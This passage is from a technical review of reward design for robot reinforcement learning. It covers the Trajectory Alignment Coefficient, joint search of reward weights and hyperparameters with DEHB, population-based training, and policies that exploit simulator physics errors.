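A designer still has to check that a reward describes the task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose doing this before any training, with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some recorded runs from best to worst. The designer then calculates the total discounted reward of each run, which gives a second ranking, and measures how well the two agree:

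TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Their example is a self-driving car:

| Outcome | Total reward | Rank by reward | Rank by person |
|---|---|---|---|
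| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of driving safely, 10% chance of crashing | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The disagreement shows that the penalty for crashing is too small for this person, who would rather stay parked than accept a 10 per cent chance of a crash.

The score compares whole runs instead of single states, so it is well suited to catching the mistake that most of Booth and colleagues' experts made. It could also have helped with the shuffling robot from the section on hand tuning. An engineer with one recording of a shuffle and one of a proper walk could see at once that an air-time weight of 0.01 ranks the shuffle above the walk, and that raising the weight to 0.1 corrects the order.

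TAC is much less useful against overfitting. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the score, so the participant who submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100) would have received the same score for (−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1). Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score either, if the runs being compared start from the same distribution of states. This is sensible for judging whether a reward describes the task, but either change can greatly affect learning.

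### Two user studies

Muslimani and colleagues first tested TAC on Hungry Thirsty. Eleven practitioners saw a ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two rewards, many of them taken from Booth and colleagues' participants. Given only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right 93 per cent of the time with the TAC scores, and 95 per cent with both the scores and a plot of the rankings.

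This test was favourable because the ranking came from the task metric, so it contained no human errors, and participants only had to choose between finished rewards. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to robot tuning in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and marked the better landing in each. All participants saw 15 of these pairs and the total reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the TAC score.

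The researchers then trained SAC agents on everyone's final weights. Agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts for the group with TAC and 20 per cent for the group without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The group without TAC had five people and a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person in that group had chosen weights that worked, the result would have changed considerably.

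Participants with TAC reported a workload about 30 per cent lower, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Each adjustment was quick because no training took place in between. Even so, their weights produced much worse results than Lunar Lander's standard reward, which led agents to land on the pad every time.

To save people this work, Muslimani and colleagues also let a computer fit the weights. Changing a weight slightly usually leaves TAC unchanged, because no pair switches order, so an optimiser can't tell which direction to go. They replaced the count of pairs with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which averages

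y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

over all pairs. G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two runs, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the second, and α sets how sharply the function switches. Fitted to 148 preferences, the weights led to successful landings 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the usual method of learning from preferences. With ten runs of each, that difference could be due to chance.

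The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The team fitted a single weight, the one on progress along the track, using 1,429 comparisons that favoured faster laps. Soft-TAC raised this weight from its default of 1.0 to 7.0, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds.

Neither study involved a legged robot. Applying TAC to one would take some care in choosing the recordings, because the score covers only recorded behaviour. If every recording shows an upright robot, a set of weights can score a perfect 1 and still favour scooting with the torso on the ground. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied runs from partly trained agents with different rewards. A team that has tuned by hand for a few days will already have plenty of these, including failures.

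## Searching reward weights and learning settings together

Booth and colleagues advised searching for a training reward and the algorithm's hyperparameters together, but engineers often tune them separately. For example, *ECo-MoE* (2026), a project on evolving robots, fixed the weight on movement at 1, tried different weights on posture, height and smoothness, and ran a separate grid search over PPO's learning rates and one other setting.

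An engineer can't judge reward weights and a learning rate separately, because every training run uses both. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program does better by searching for both at once.

### The outer and inner loops

Their training reward is α(r + f), where r is a basic reward for the task, f is the weighted sum of the other reward terms and α scales the whole reward. The outer loop looks for the weights w, scale α and hyperparameters θ that

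maximise O(π), where π = Train(θ, w, α)

Train, the inner loop, runs PPO or SAC with those settings and returns a policy π. O is the average task metric over that policy's rollouts. The learning algorithm doesn't use O, so the metric can be a single number for a whole rollout, such as distance walked, even though that would be too sparse a reward for training.

Searching only the weights means holding θ fixed, and searching only the hyperparameters means holding w and α fixed. The team compared both with the joint search on four simulated tasks:

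| Task | Task metric | Weights searched | Hours per search, PPO | Hours per search, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landing time | 4 | 4 | 60 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | Distance | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Humanoid | Distance | 3 | 36 | 60 |
| Wipe (robot arm cleaning a table) | Dirt removed | 7 | not run | 120 |

The joint search also covered seven hyperparameters for PPO or four for SAC, including the learning rate and discount factor. One of the seven "weights" in the Wipe task is a tolerance, because it sits inside the function that scores the sponge's distance from the dirt.

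### How DEHB chooses what to try

The outer loop used DEHB, a search algorithm that Awad, Mallik and Hutter (2021), in *DEHB*, designed for problems where each trial is expensive. It saves time by giving most candidates only a short training. In their example, the longest training is 27 times as long as the shortest:

1. Draw 27 candidates at random and train each for 1 unit of time.
2. Train the best 9 for 3 units, the best 3 of those for 9 units, and the best one for 27 units.
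3. Repeat the process starting at 3 units, then at 9 and at 27, so that the search doesn't depend entirely on very short trainings.

The first two steps use 108 units, the same as four full trainings. Training all 27 candidates in full would use almost seven times as many.

After the first pass, DEHB stops drawing candidates at random and makes new ones by differential evolution. It picks three parents, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and combines them into a mutant:

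v = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃)

Awad and colleagues set F to 0.5. Each value in the new candidate, the child, then has a 50 per cent chance of coming from the mutant. Otherwise it comes from an existing candidate. Here is an invented example with the three Humanoid weights:

| | Forward progress | Staying upright | Joint force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Parent 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Parent 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
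| Mutant | 8 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Existing candidate | 5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Child | 8 | 4 | 0.3 |

DEHB uses the differences between existing candidates to create a new one, changing several weights at once. These changes get smaller as the good candidates become more alike. DEHB then trains with the new candidate and keeps it only if it beats the existing one.

From this point on, DEHB uses the best candidates from short trainings as parents for the candidates it trains for longer, instead of moving them up directly. Awad and colleagues also keep a separate population for each training length, so the search can still make progress if short trainings are a poor guide to long ones.

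Short trials could be a poor guide to choosing weights for walking robots. High penalties often slow down early learning, so a short trial would favour weights that give a quick, rough gait. A penalty curriculum makes this worse. Under Hwangbo and colleagues' schedule, a trial that stopped after a ninth of 1,000 iterations would end with the penalties at about 42 per cent of their full size. An engineer could compress the schedule to fit each trial, but would then be testing a different schedule.

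Dierkes and colleagues trained candidates for a ninth, a third or all of the normal number of steps and averaged each candidate's score over three seeds.

### Sharp boundaries on Lunar Lander

Before running the searches, the team mapped how reward weights and hyperparameters interact when PPO learns Lunar Lander. They paired one reward weight (on distance, speed or tilt) with one hyperparameter (the discount factor, the learning rate or λ, which affects how PPO estimates the value of an action). For each pair, they tried every combination of 100 values of each with ten seeds, a total of 100,000 trainings, and kept all other settings at their baseline values.

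The best distance weight changed a lot with the hyperparameters, and the best speed weight changed less. The tilt weight hardly interacted with them, and its best value was usually close to zero. In some maps, the boundary between success and failure was sharp, so a small change in a weight could make training fail. Some ranges of weights failed with every hyperparameter value the team tried.

An invented example shows why this is a problem for someone who tunes one thing at a time. The numbers are landing times, so lower is better:

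| | Distance weight 50 | Distance weight 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 | 250 | 400 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 380 | 210 |

An engineer who starts at 250 gets a worse result by changing either setting alone, so they would probably stop there, even though changing both would improve the result to 210. Sharp boundaries are also risky because a weight that works well just inside one can fail after a small change to the discount factor. It's safer to choose a weight for which nearby values on both sides also work, and to recheck it whenever a hyperparameter changes.

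Hyperparameters seem to interact less with each other. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found almost no complex interactions between hyperparameters on two simple control tasks. Across a wider set of tasks, performance mostly changed gradually as a setting varied.

The Lunar Lander maps are a limited guide to tuning, even for that task. The best candidates from the joint search often fell outside the maps' good regions, probably because the search had also changed their other settings.

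### Results on the four tasks

The team ran each search five times, retrained each winner with ten new seeds and reported medians. The new seeds matter because a search can pick settings that happen to suit its tuning seeds, as Eimer and colleagues showed.

| Task and algorithm | Baseline | Weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both, weights drawn at random | Both, using DEHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
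| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 5,913 | 6,033 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,112 | 5,433 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 134 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,013 | 8,049 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 262 | 234 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 171 | 177 |

On Humanoid with SAC, the joint search improved on the baseline by 84 per cent and on the weights-only search by 14 per cent. The gain on Wipe was much smaller, from 132 with the hyperparameter search to 136 with the joint search, but the maximum score is 142.

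It's hard to tell in advance whether the weights or the hyperparameters need more work. For Humanoid, tuning the weights helped more with SAC, and tuning the hyperparameters helped more with PPO. For Wipe, nearly all the improvement came from the hyperparameters, so someone who blamed the reward for the arm's poor cleaning and tuned only the weights would have gained just seven points.

PPO on Ant is the exception. Tuning only the hyperparameters gave 8,111 and the joint search gave 8,049, a statistically significant difference of less than 1 per cent. Ant's default weights already worked well, so searching over them mostly used up trials.

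The best weights for Humanoid were similar for PPO and SAC. The default reward weights forward progress a quarter as much as staying upright, while the best PPO candidate weighted it 3.3 times as much and the best SAC candidate 2.5 times as much. This is some evidence that a reward can suit more than one algorithm. However, the metric was distance, so any sensible search would probably have raised the weight on forward progress.

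Separating the reward's overall scale from the ratios between the weights also helped SAC. On Ant and Humanoid, Dierkes and colleagues rescaled each set of weights to a fixed total and let DEHB choose α separately. On Ant this gave 8,199, compared with 7,625 when the weights also set the scale. On Humanoid the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

### Why random weights did so well

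In the random-weights column, DEHB still chose the hyperparameters, but each candidate got randomly drawn weights. On Humanoid with SAC, this came within 2 per cent of the full method, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.99).

The evolutionary method of choosing the next weights added little in this case. That doesn't mean any weights will do, because the search still kept the best of many random draws. The evolutionary method did clearly better with PPO on Humanoid and Lunar Lander, but the gains were modest compared with Awad and colleagues' headline result, in which DEHB tuned ordinary neural networks up to 1,000 times faster than random search.

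Random search is a strong baseline. With three weights and 27 trials, a grid tests only three values of each weight, while random search tests 27, which is an advantage if only one of the weights matters much. Eimer and colleagues compared random search with DEHB and a population-based method, giving each the equivalent of ten full training runs. DEHB was the most consistent, and random search came second overall. A more elaborate method for tuning weights should therefore have to beat random search with the same number of training runs.

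### When better cleaning earns less reward

On the wiping task, policies from the joint search cleaned more dirt than those from the hyperparameter search but scored lower on the task's default reward, at 127 compared with 134. The default reward gives the arm points for touching the table, so a policy that leaves some dirt and keeps touching the table until time runs out can score higher than one that finishes quickly. Comparing the policies by default reward would therefore have favored the ones that cleaned less.

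The best Wipe candidate also shows how closely weights and hyperparameters can depend on each other. Its contact weight was 0.594, nearly 60 times the default, but its discount factor was only 0.83, which limits the return from prolonged contact. If the contact term is 1 at every step, touching the table indefinitely gives a discounted return of 0.594/(1 − 0.83), or about 3.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return would be about 59. Anyone who copied the weights but kept a discount factor of 0.99 could easily end up with an arm that never finishes the task. Dierkes and colleagues say that people should use the published weights and hyperparameters together.

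### Cost

Each search used as much computation as 133 full trainings with PPO or 80 with SAC. The Humanoid search with SAC took 60 hours on about six GPUs, or about 360 GPU-hours. Searching reward weights and learning settings together had the same budget as searching either alone. In most of the SAC experiments, the joint search matched the best single search after about a third of its budget.

Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal, a legged robot, trains on rough ground in 20 minutes. At that speed, 80 to 133 trainings would take 27 to 44 hours on one GPU. This is similar to the two days Hwangbo and colleagues estimated for tuning by hand, but the search would take much less of the engineer's time. For the H1 humanoid, which Arm trains in 80 minutes, the search would take about 4.5 to 7.5 days.

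### Penalising variance

A policy with a good average can still do badly in some rollouts. Dierkes and colleagues repeated most of the searches with a second score, the mean task metric minus its standard deviation across rollouts. For Humanoid with SAC, the variation between rollouts fell from 12 to 1 per cent of the mean, and the distance rose slightly, from 6,033 to 6,103. For Ant with PPO, the variation fell from 12 to 6 per cent, and the distance fell by less than 2 per cent. For Wipe, however, the score fell from 136 to 130 and the variation rose from 8 to 10 per cent.

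This penalty covers differences between rollouts of one trained policy, but it doesn't directly address settings that produce a good policy with one seed and a useless one with the next. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026) penalise this variance between seeds in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*. They tuned only hyperparameters, but the same idea would apply to reward weights.

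Measuring variance between trainings takes a lot of compute because it requires repeated runs. Che and colleagues' method, a form of Bayesian optimisation, repeats each setting between 2 and 20 times. It stops repeating a setting early if even an optimistic estimate for it falls below a cautious estimate for the best one so far. On the tasks where every method closed three-quarters of the gap to the best setting, this method needed about 194 trainings to do so, compared with 305 when it repeated every setting 20 times.

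Che and colleagues' score subtracts the variance instead of the standard deviation, so the ranking of settings can change with the units. Suppose setting A averages 5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and setting B averages 4 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. In metres, A scores higher, with 5 − 1 = 4 against 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. In decimetres, B scores higher, with 40 − 25 = 15 against 50 − 100 = −50. Dierkes and colleagues' version doesn't have this problem. Che and colleagues point out that their score doesn't directly target the chance of failure, which is often what a robotics team cares about most.

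### Applying the method to a walking robot's reward

Dierkes and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, on tasks with metrics that are easy to write down. Distance alone is a poor metric for a real walking robot, as the flailing humanoids in the section on hand tuning showed. The team saw better behaviour in their videos but didn't have people rate it. A search for a real robot would need a metric that also covers things like smoothness, foot impacts and energy use. Combining these into one score requires choosing weights for them, so some of the tuning problem remains.

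An earlier paper, *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion* (2023), ran a grid search over just two weights, those on speed and torque, for ANYmal and for a quadruped weighing more than 200 kg. It left the other weights fixed because searching them all would have taken too much computation. It judged each policy by a hand-designed gait score that combined speed, torque and body tilt.

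Random search also gets harder as the number of weights grows. Suppose each weight has to land in one particular third of its range. The chance that at least one of 80 random draws gets every weight right is 95 per cent for three weights, under 4 per cent for seven and about 1 in 180,000 for fifteen. Random weights did well on Wipe, which has seven, so most of those weights probably didn't need to be so precise. The same may be true of some of a walking robot's weights, but nobody knows which ones before the search.

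The search ranges would also need to change. Dierkes and colleagues searched each weight on a linear scale from zero to the next power of ten above its default, or to 1 if that was higher. The Unitree reward's torque weight of 0.0002 would therefore get a range of 0 to 1. About 99.9 per cent of random draws would be more than five times the original weight, and the robot would almost certainly stand still. A logarithmic scale, which the team already used for learning rates, would fix this.

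Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, came closer to a real walking reward. Their method, MORSE, searched nine weights for a simulated Unitree A1, covering the eight terms in the first section's Unitree table plus a penalty for tilting. MORSE adjusts the weights during training by estimating which changes would raise the success rate. When progress stalls, it may jump to weights unlike those it has already tried and restart the policy. It matched the hand-tuned weights' success rate and took less than an hour and a half on one GPU. Without the jumps, it often got stuck. The team also trained about 100 policies for a simulated two-legged walker whose reward had three weights and found many local optima, so a search that only takes small steps can get stuck even when there are few weights.

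Random search also did well on artificial test functions, where jumping to random weights scored 0.84 on average, compared with 0.87 for MORSE's method of favoring unfamiliar weights.

MORSE still depended on hand tuning for its definition of success, which used limits measured on a policy trained with the hand-tuned weights. For the A1, a run succeeded if the robot stayed up and kept its speed-tracking error and action rate below set limits. Someone with a new robot would have to set those limits without a good policy to measure. The definition also ignores torque, so a policy could pass while straining the robot's motors. MORSE kept the learning settings fixed, and it reports that very large sets of weights remain difficult.

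Joint search may also be unnecessary when good defaults exist. Sabatini and colleagues found that one set of hyperparameters for their modified SAC worked on all of their robots. A team working with a common robot and a well-tested codebase could reasonably start with existing defaults, and search only when the task is new or the robot won't learn.

Searching over weights can't add a missing reward term. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond Scripted Search* that numerical methods in general can change a reward's constants but not its structure. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), researchers retuned only the weights of two rewards that had produced poor racing policies. One policy improved, but new weights weren't enough for the other.

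## Evolving reward weights in populations of agents

Population-based training (PBT) changes the reward weights while the agents are still learning, so it produces a trained policy and a schedule of weights together, whereas DEHB, the search algorithm in the previous section, returns one fixed set of weights. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced PBT mainly for tuning training settings such as the learning rate. Other researchers have since used it on rewards.

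### Copying and perturbing

One version of the method works like this:

1. Start 10 to 80 agents, each with its own network and randomly chosen settings.
2. Train them all in parallel for an interval, such as 1 to 10 million steps.
3. Score every agent and rank them.
4. Each agent in the bottom 20 per cent copies the network and settings of a random agent from the top 20 per cent.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, then return to step 2.

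In an invented example, five walking robots differ only in their torque weight, and their score combines speed tracking and energy use.

| Agent | Torque weight | Score | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 40 | Continues |
| B | 0.0002 | 36 | Continues |
| C | 0.0003 | 30 | Continues |
| D | 0.0004 | 25 | Continues |
| E | 0.0008 | 5 | Copies A's network, with a weight of 0.00012 |

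Agent E was barely moving, and now it walks as well as A. Suppose E then overtakes A, and another agent copies E and raises the penalty weight to 0.000144. If that agent eventually wins, its network will have trained at 0.0001, then 0.00012, then 0.000144. It will have followed a rising penalty schedule, as ANYmal did, without anyone having designed one for it.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a toy problem that has two weights. The goal is to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but the two workers can only optimise 1.2 − (w₁x² + w₂y²), one with weights of (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Alone, each worker brings one variable to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, for a score of about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the better one's x and y every four steps and slightly changes its weights, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes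 from copying, because one worker can continue from the point the other reached.

### Why agents can't compete on their own reward

Like any tuning method, PBT has to compare agents by a fixed task metric instead of their own total rewards. Otherwise, it could select agents for higher speed-tracking weights and lower penalty weights instead of better walking. After ten rounds of 20 per cent changes in those directions, the speed-tracking weight would be 6.2 times its original value and a penalty weight about a tenth.

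A metric such as winning can be too sparse to train on directly. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to seize each other's flags. Agents trained only on wins and losses learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. They evolved these weights along with the learning settings, selecting agents by their estimated probability of winning.

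The weights changed as the agents improved. The weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled.

The researchers also trained a population with fixed weights taken from the game's own points system. In a separate test without opponents, pairs of agents with evolved weights captured an average of 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for pairs with fixed weights. Part of that gain may come from the starting weights, because the evolving agents began with a hand-chosen plus or minus sign for all 13 events, while the points system gives no points for seven of them.

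### Dexterous arms and hands

In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) applied PBT to a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand (23 joints in total) and to a pair of such arms. The robots had to pick up objects and hold them in place, throw them into a container, or turn them to a target orientation.

The top 30 per cent of agents continued unchanged. The middle 40 per cent kept their networks, but their settings could mutate. The bottom 30 per cent each copied an agent from the top group and mutated the copied settings. At each mutation, most settings had a 20 per cent chance of changing, up or down, by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5.

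In the holding and turning tasks, each agent started with a position tolerance of 7.5 cm, which shrank towards 1 cm as the agent succeeded. Using successes alone as the task metric would have favoured agents whose task was still easy. Petrenko and colleagues therefore scored agents mainly on how far their tolerance had shrunk, and counted successes in full only at 1 cm. An agent with ten consecutive successes at 4 cm scores 0.64, compared with 3 for an agent with two successes at 1 cm.

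The best of eight PBT agents did better on all five tasks than the best of eight ordinary PPO runs that used the same total computation. In the single-arm turning task, none of the ordinary runs reached the 1 cm tolerance.

It's tempting to credit the evolved reward, but the published weights give little support for that. These are the values for the best agent in one two-armed experiment:

| Reward | Initial weight | Evolved weight | Change relative to the success bonus |
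|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand towards the object | 50 | 74.8 | +13% |
| Lifting the object | 20 | 22.1 | −16% |
| Bonus for lifting it 15 cm | 300 | 414.4 | +4% |
| Moving the object towards the target | 200 | 263.5 | 0% |
| Bonus for success | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | – |

Most of the change in the reward weights is in their overall scale, which should matter little because the software normalises returns. Each increase is also small enough for a single mutation to have produced it, so some may be random drift. Two learning settings changed more than any reward weight. The limit on how much each PPO update can change the policy rose from 0.1 to 0.26, and the number of passes PPO makes over each batch of data fell from two to one. The ordinary runs also lacked copying, so the comparison can't show how much the reward weights contributed.

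The population didn't evolve the penalty on joint speed. If its weight stayed fixed while the larger rewards rose by about a third, the penalty became roughly a quarter weaker relative to them. The metric didn't measure gentleness either, so agents gained no selection advantage from moving gently. Petrenko and colleagues warn that their policies push the robot to its limits and could damage real equipment.

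### Training every agent from scratch

Google researchers called AutoRL "evolutionary", but its agents never copy one another's networks. Each trial trains a new agent with fixed reward weights, and an optimiser uses the completed trials to propose the next set. Like DEHB, AutoRL produces one set of reward weights.

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, used AutoRL to train a wheeled robot to drive to a goal and to follow a path. They first searched for the reward weights that led to the best task completion. They then fixed those weights and searched for the sizes of the network's layers. Because every agent now had the same reward function, they could compare agents by total reward.

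The weights would have been hard for a person to guess. The collision penalty was 34.2 when the robot followed a path but only 0.12 when it drove to a goal, less than the 0.45 penalty for each time step. The goal-driving reward also included a term for keeping its distance from obstacles, which may be why the collision penalty could be so small.

On the training map, the share of goals reached rose from 0.54 with hand tuning to 0.90, and the share of path waypoints reached rose from 0.26 to 0.56. The gains were smaller in three larger buildings:

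| Task | Hand-tuned success | AutoRL success |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to a goal | 86.5% | 89% |
| Following a path | 88.3% | 98.7% |

The robot had more time in these tests, which may have helped the hand-tuned policies because they tended to twirl, alternating between forward and reverse, and so took longer routes. The figures also include the effect of the network search, so the new weights don't account for all of the gain.

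The policies then worked on a real Fetch robot without further tuning. It followed an 80-metre path three times without a collision and got through a narrow corridor in all four attempts. The only failures came from obstacles that its flat laser scanner couldn't detect, such as people's feet.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, compared searching for better rewards with searching for better learning settings on four simulated tasks. With SAC, tuning the reward gave better results on every task. With PPO, it gave better results on the two-legged walker and the humanoid, but not on the four-legged ant or on a humanoid learning to stand up.

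The largest gain was with SAC on the humanoid, which travelled 489 per cent further with tuned rewards than with tuned learning settings. That figure is a poor guide to other projects, as Dierkes and colleagues found an advantage of 8 per cent in a similar comparison, also with SAC on a simulated humanoid.

The best weights differed between algorithms. For the humanoid's distance task, the weight on forward speed was 2.7 times the weight on impacts with SAC, but 0.23 times with PPO. This is consistent with Booth and colleagues' warning about rewards fitted to one algorithm. It could also mean that many different weights work about equally well. Repeated searches with the same algorithm would help distinguish between these explanations.

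The choice of metric also affected the style of movement. In the standing-up task with SAC, agents selected for height rose steadily to just above a kneeling position, while those selected for the standard reward stood up fully but then repeatedly fell and got up again.

### Computation and population size

| Project | Agents | Reward weights | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 1,000, up to 100 at a time | 6 for goals, 4 for paths | 12 days |
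| Faust and colleagues | Up to 1,000, 100 at a time | 3 or 4 | About 10 times as long as one training run |
| Jaderberg and colleagues, Capture the Flag | 30 at once | 13 | 2 billion steps per agent |
| Petrenko and colleagues | 8, 16 or 32 at once | 5 | 240 GPU-hours for 8 single-arm agents, about 1,900 for the run with 32 |

PBT takes about as long as one training run if every agent has its own GPU. For a robot that learns to walk in 20 minutes, like Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal, 32 agents would use about 11 GPU-hours, less than half of what Dierkes and colleagues' searches would need.

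Researchers disagree about how many agents PBT needs. In the original paper, populations of 10 or fewer gave erratic results, and 20 to 40 agents were enough. Eimer and colleagues say the original method needs more than 64, but that a later version, PB2, can work with as few as four. PB2 replaces the random perturbations with a statistical model that predicts which settings will improve the score most.

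### Greedy selection

PBT selects agents by their progress so far, so it can discard one that would have done best in the end. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Lowering it often brings a quick improvement, so PBT tends to lower it too early, while good hand-made schedules keep it high for much longer.

Penalty weights can have the same problem. If the metric is speed tracking, agents with low smoothness penalties will probably learn fastest and take over the population. Hand-designed curricula also begin with low penalties but then raise them. PBT does not favor raising them unless the metric includes smoothness, and if smoothness is added later, every agent may already be descended from one with a rough gait.

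In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, the best agent in the largest population sometimes put the object back on the table, turned it and picked it up again. This was slower than turning it in the hand, but the robot was less likely to drop it. A greedy search could miss this strategy. Only the population of 32 found solutions with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to such long-term benefits.

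A longer interval between rounds of copying makes PBT less greedy, but weak agents then waste more computation. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary PBT could eventually fall behind random search. They split 32 agents into four groups of eight, with copying intervals ranging from 1 million to 50 million steps.

The groups exchange agents, but what is copied depends on the direction. When an agent in a fast group falls behind one in a slower group, it can copy both the network and the settings. When an agent in a slow group falls behind one in a faster group, it copies only the network, so it doesn't pick up settings that favor short-term gains. On simulated control tasks, this gave better long-term results than ordinary PBT.

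*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) uses a single small population and starts with short intervals. When progress stalls, it restarts with a longer interval. Half the networks keep part of what they have learned, with noise added, and the other half start afresh. With a budget of eight full training runs, the method on average matched or beat five earlier versions of PBT and random search on eight tasks, four of which were simulated control tasks. Both projects tuned learning settings, so their benefit for reward weights is untested.

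### Reusing an evolved schedule

The final weights from PBT describe only the last part of training. In Jaderberg and colleagues' original experiments, agents that used PBT's final learning settings from the start did worse than agents trained with the full method. *Population Based Training for Data Augmentation and Regularization in Speech Recognition* (2020) reports a similar test in which the final settings did much worse than even the untuned baseline. The table of evolved weights for the robot hands therefore can't be relied on to train another pair.

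Copying the whole schedule may not work either, because PBT also benefits from luck. Some agents happen to explore well, and the others copy their networks. Doulazmi and colleagues found that this copying could greatly improve performance even when they didn't tune any settings. A single agent that follows the winner's schedule from scratch has no other agents to copy from.

An evolved schedule can also be hard to simplify. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), the best model's settings moved back and forth between quite different combinations during training. Anyone who wants to reuse a schedule should log every change in the winner's ancestry, including the copies, and retrain with that schedule on several new seeds. AutoRL's results are easier to check because its weights stay fixed throughout each trial.

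### Use on legged robots

No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to use PBT to evolve reward weights for a legged robot. However, *Isaac Lab* (2025), a widely used robot simulation framework, includes a version of DexPBT that users can apply to other tasks.

Recent work with PBT has focused more on robot hands. *ADEPT* (2026) trains a policy to reposition objects, using about 228 years of simulated experience across the population. It searches over PPO's settings and the settings that control how much the simulation varies. An agent slightly behind the leader changes only its settings, while one far behind also copies a better network. The agent that copies a network keeps its own difficulty level, which is usually easier and gives it time to catch up.

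An engineer using PBT on a walking robot would have to shorten the waiting periods. Petrenko and colleagues waited 200 million steps before the first round of copying, and paused for another 50 million after a mutation to let the agent adapt. Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal needs only about 150 million steps to learn to walk on rough ground, so with the same delay it would finish training before any agent had copied another.

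## Tuning against simulated and real performance

Nearly all the tuning programs in the last two sections scored their policies in a simulator. Simulators only approximate motors, friction and contact, so a policy that exploits an error in the simulated physics can score as well as one that walks properly. A program that tries hundreds of sets of weights is more likely to find such a policy than an engineer who tries ten, and it will keep the policy because the score is high.

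### Earning reward from simulator errors

In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a Unitree A1 to climb stairs with a depth camera. Their reward penalises the absolute value of mechanical work, which is joint torque multiplied by joint speed, at a weight of 0.0001. They use the absolute value so that the policy can't earn reward from inaccuracies in the simulated contacts.

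The absolute value is needed because work can be negative. Suppose a motor applies 10 N m while its joint turns at 5 rad/s in the opposite direction. The motor is braking, and its power is −50 W. A penalty on signed work would add 0.005 to the reward at each step. On a real robot, the energy absorbed by braking must come from a source such as a descent or an earlier push. A simulator can create it by mistake, for example by pushing a foot out of the ground too hard, and the policy could learn to stamp in the way that produces the most of this spurious energy. With the absolute value, the same braking subtracts 0.005 from the reward.

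The printed formula adds up the power at all the joints before taking the absolute value, so +50 W at one joint and −50 W at another would cancel out. When reusing the term, it is probably better to take the absolute value at each joint before adding.

The team's other penalties, including one on sudden changes in foot force, were also meant to protect the hardware, but they weren't enough for a comparison policy trained without vision. With this policy, the real robot got down the stairs in every trial by falling onto each step and then steadying itself, and its rear right hip came off during the trials. A search that counted only successful descents would have given this policy a perfect score.

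Other policies have failed as soon as they ran on hardware, such as those that made ANYmal's limbs shake because the motors were simulated incorrectly. Some faults can't appear in simulation. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Open Ant* that overheating is difficult to model. If a simulator doesn't include motor temperature, its scores can't show that a torque weight is too low to keep the motors cool.

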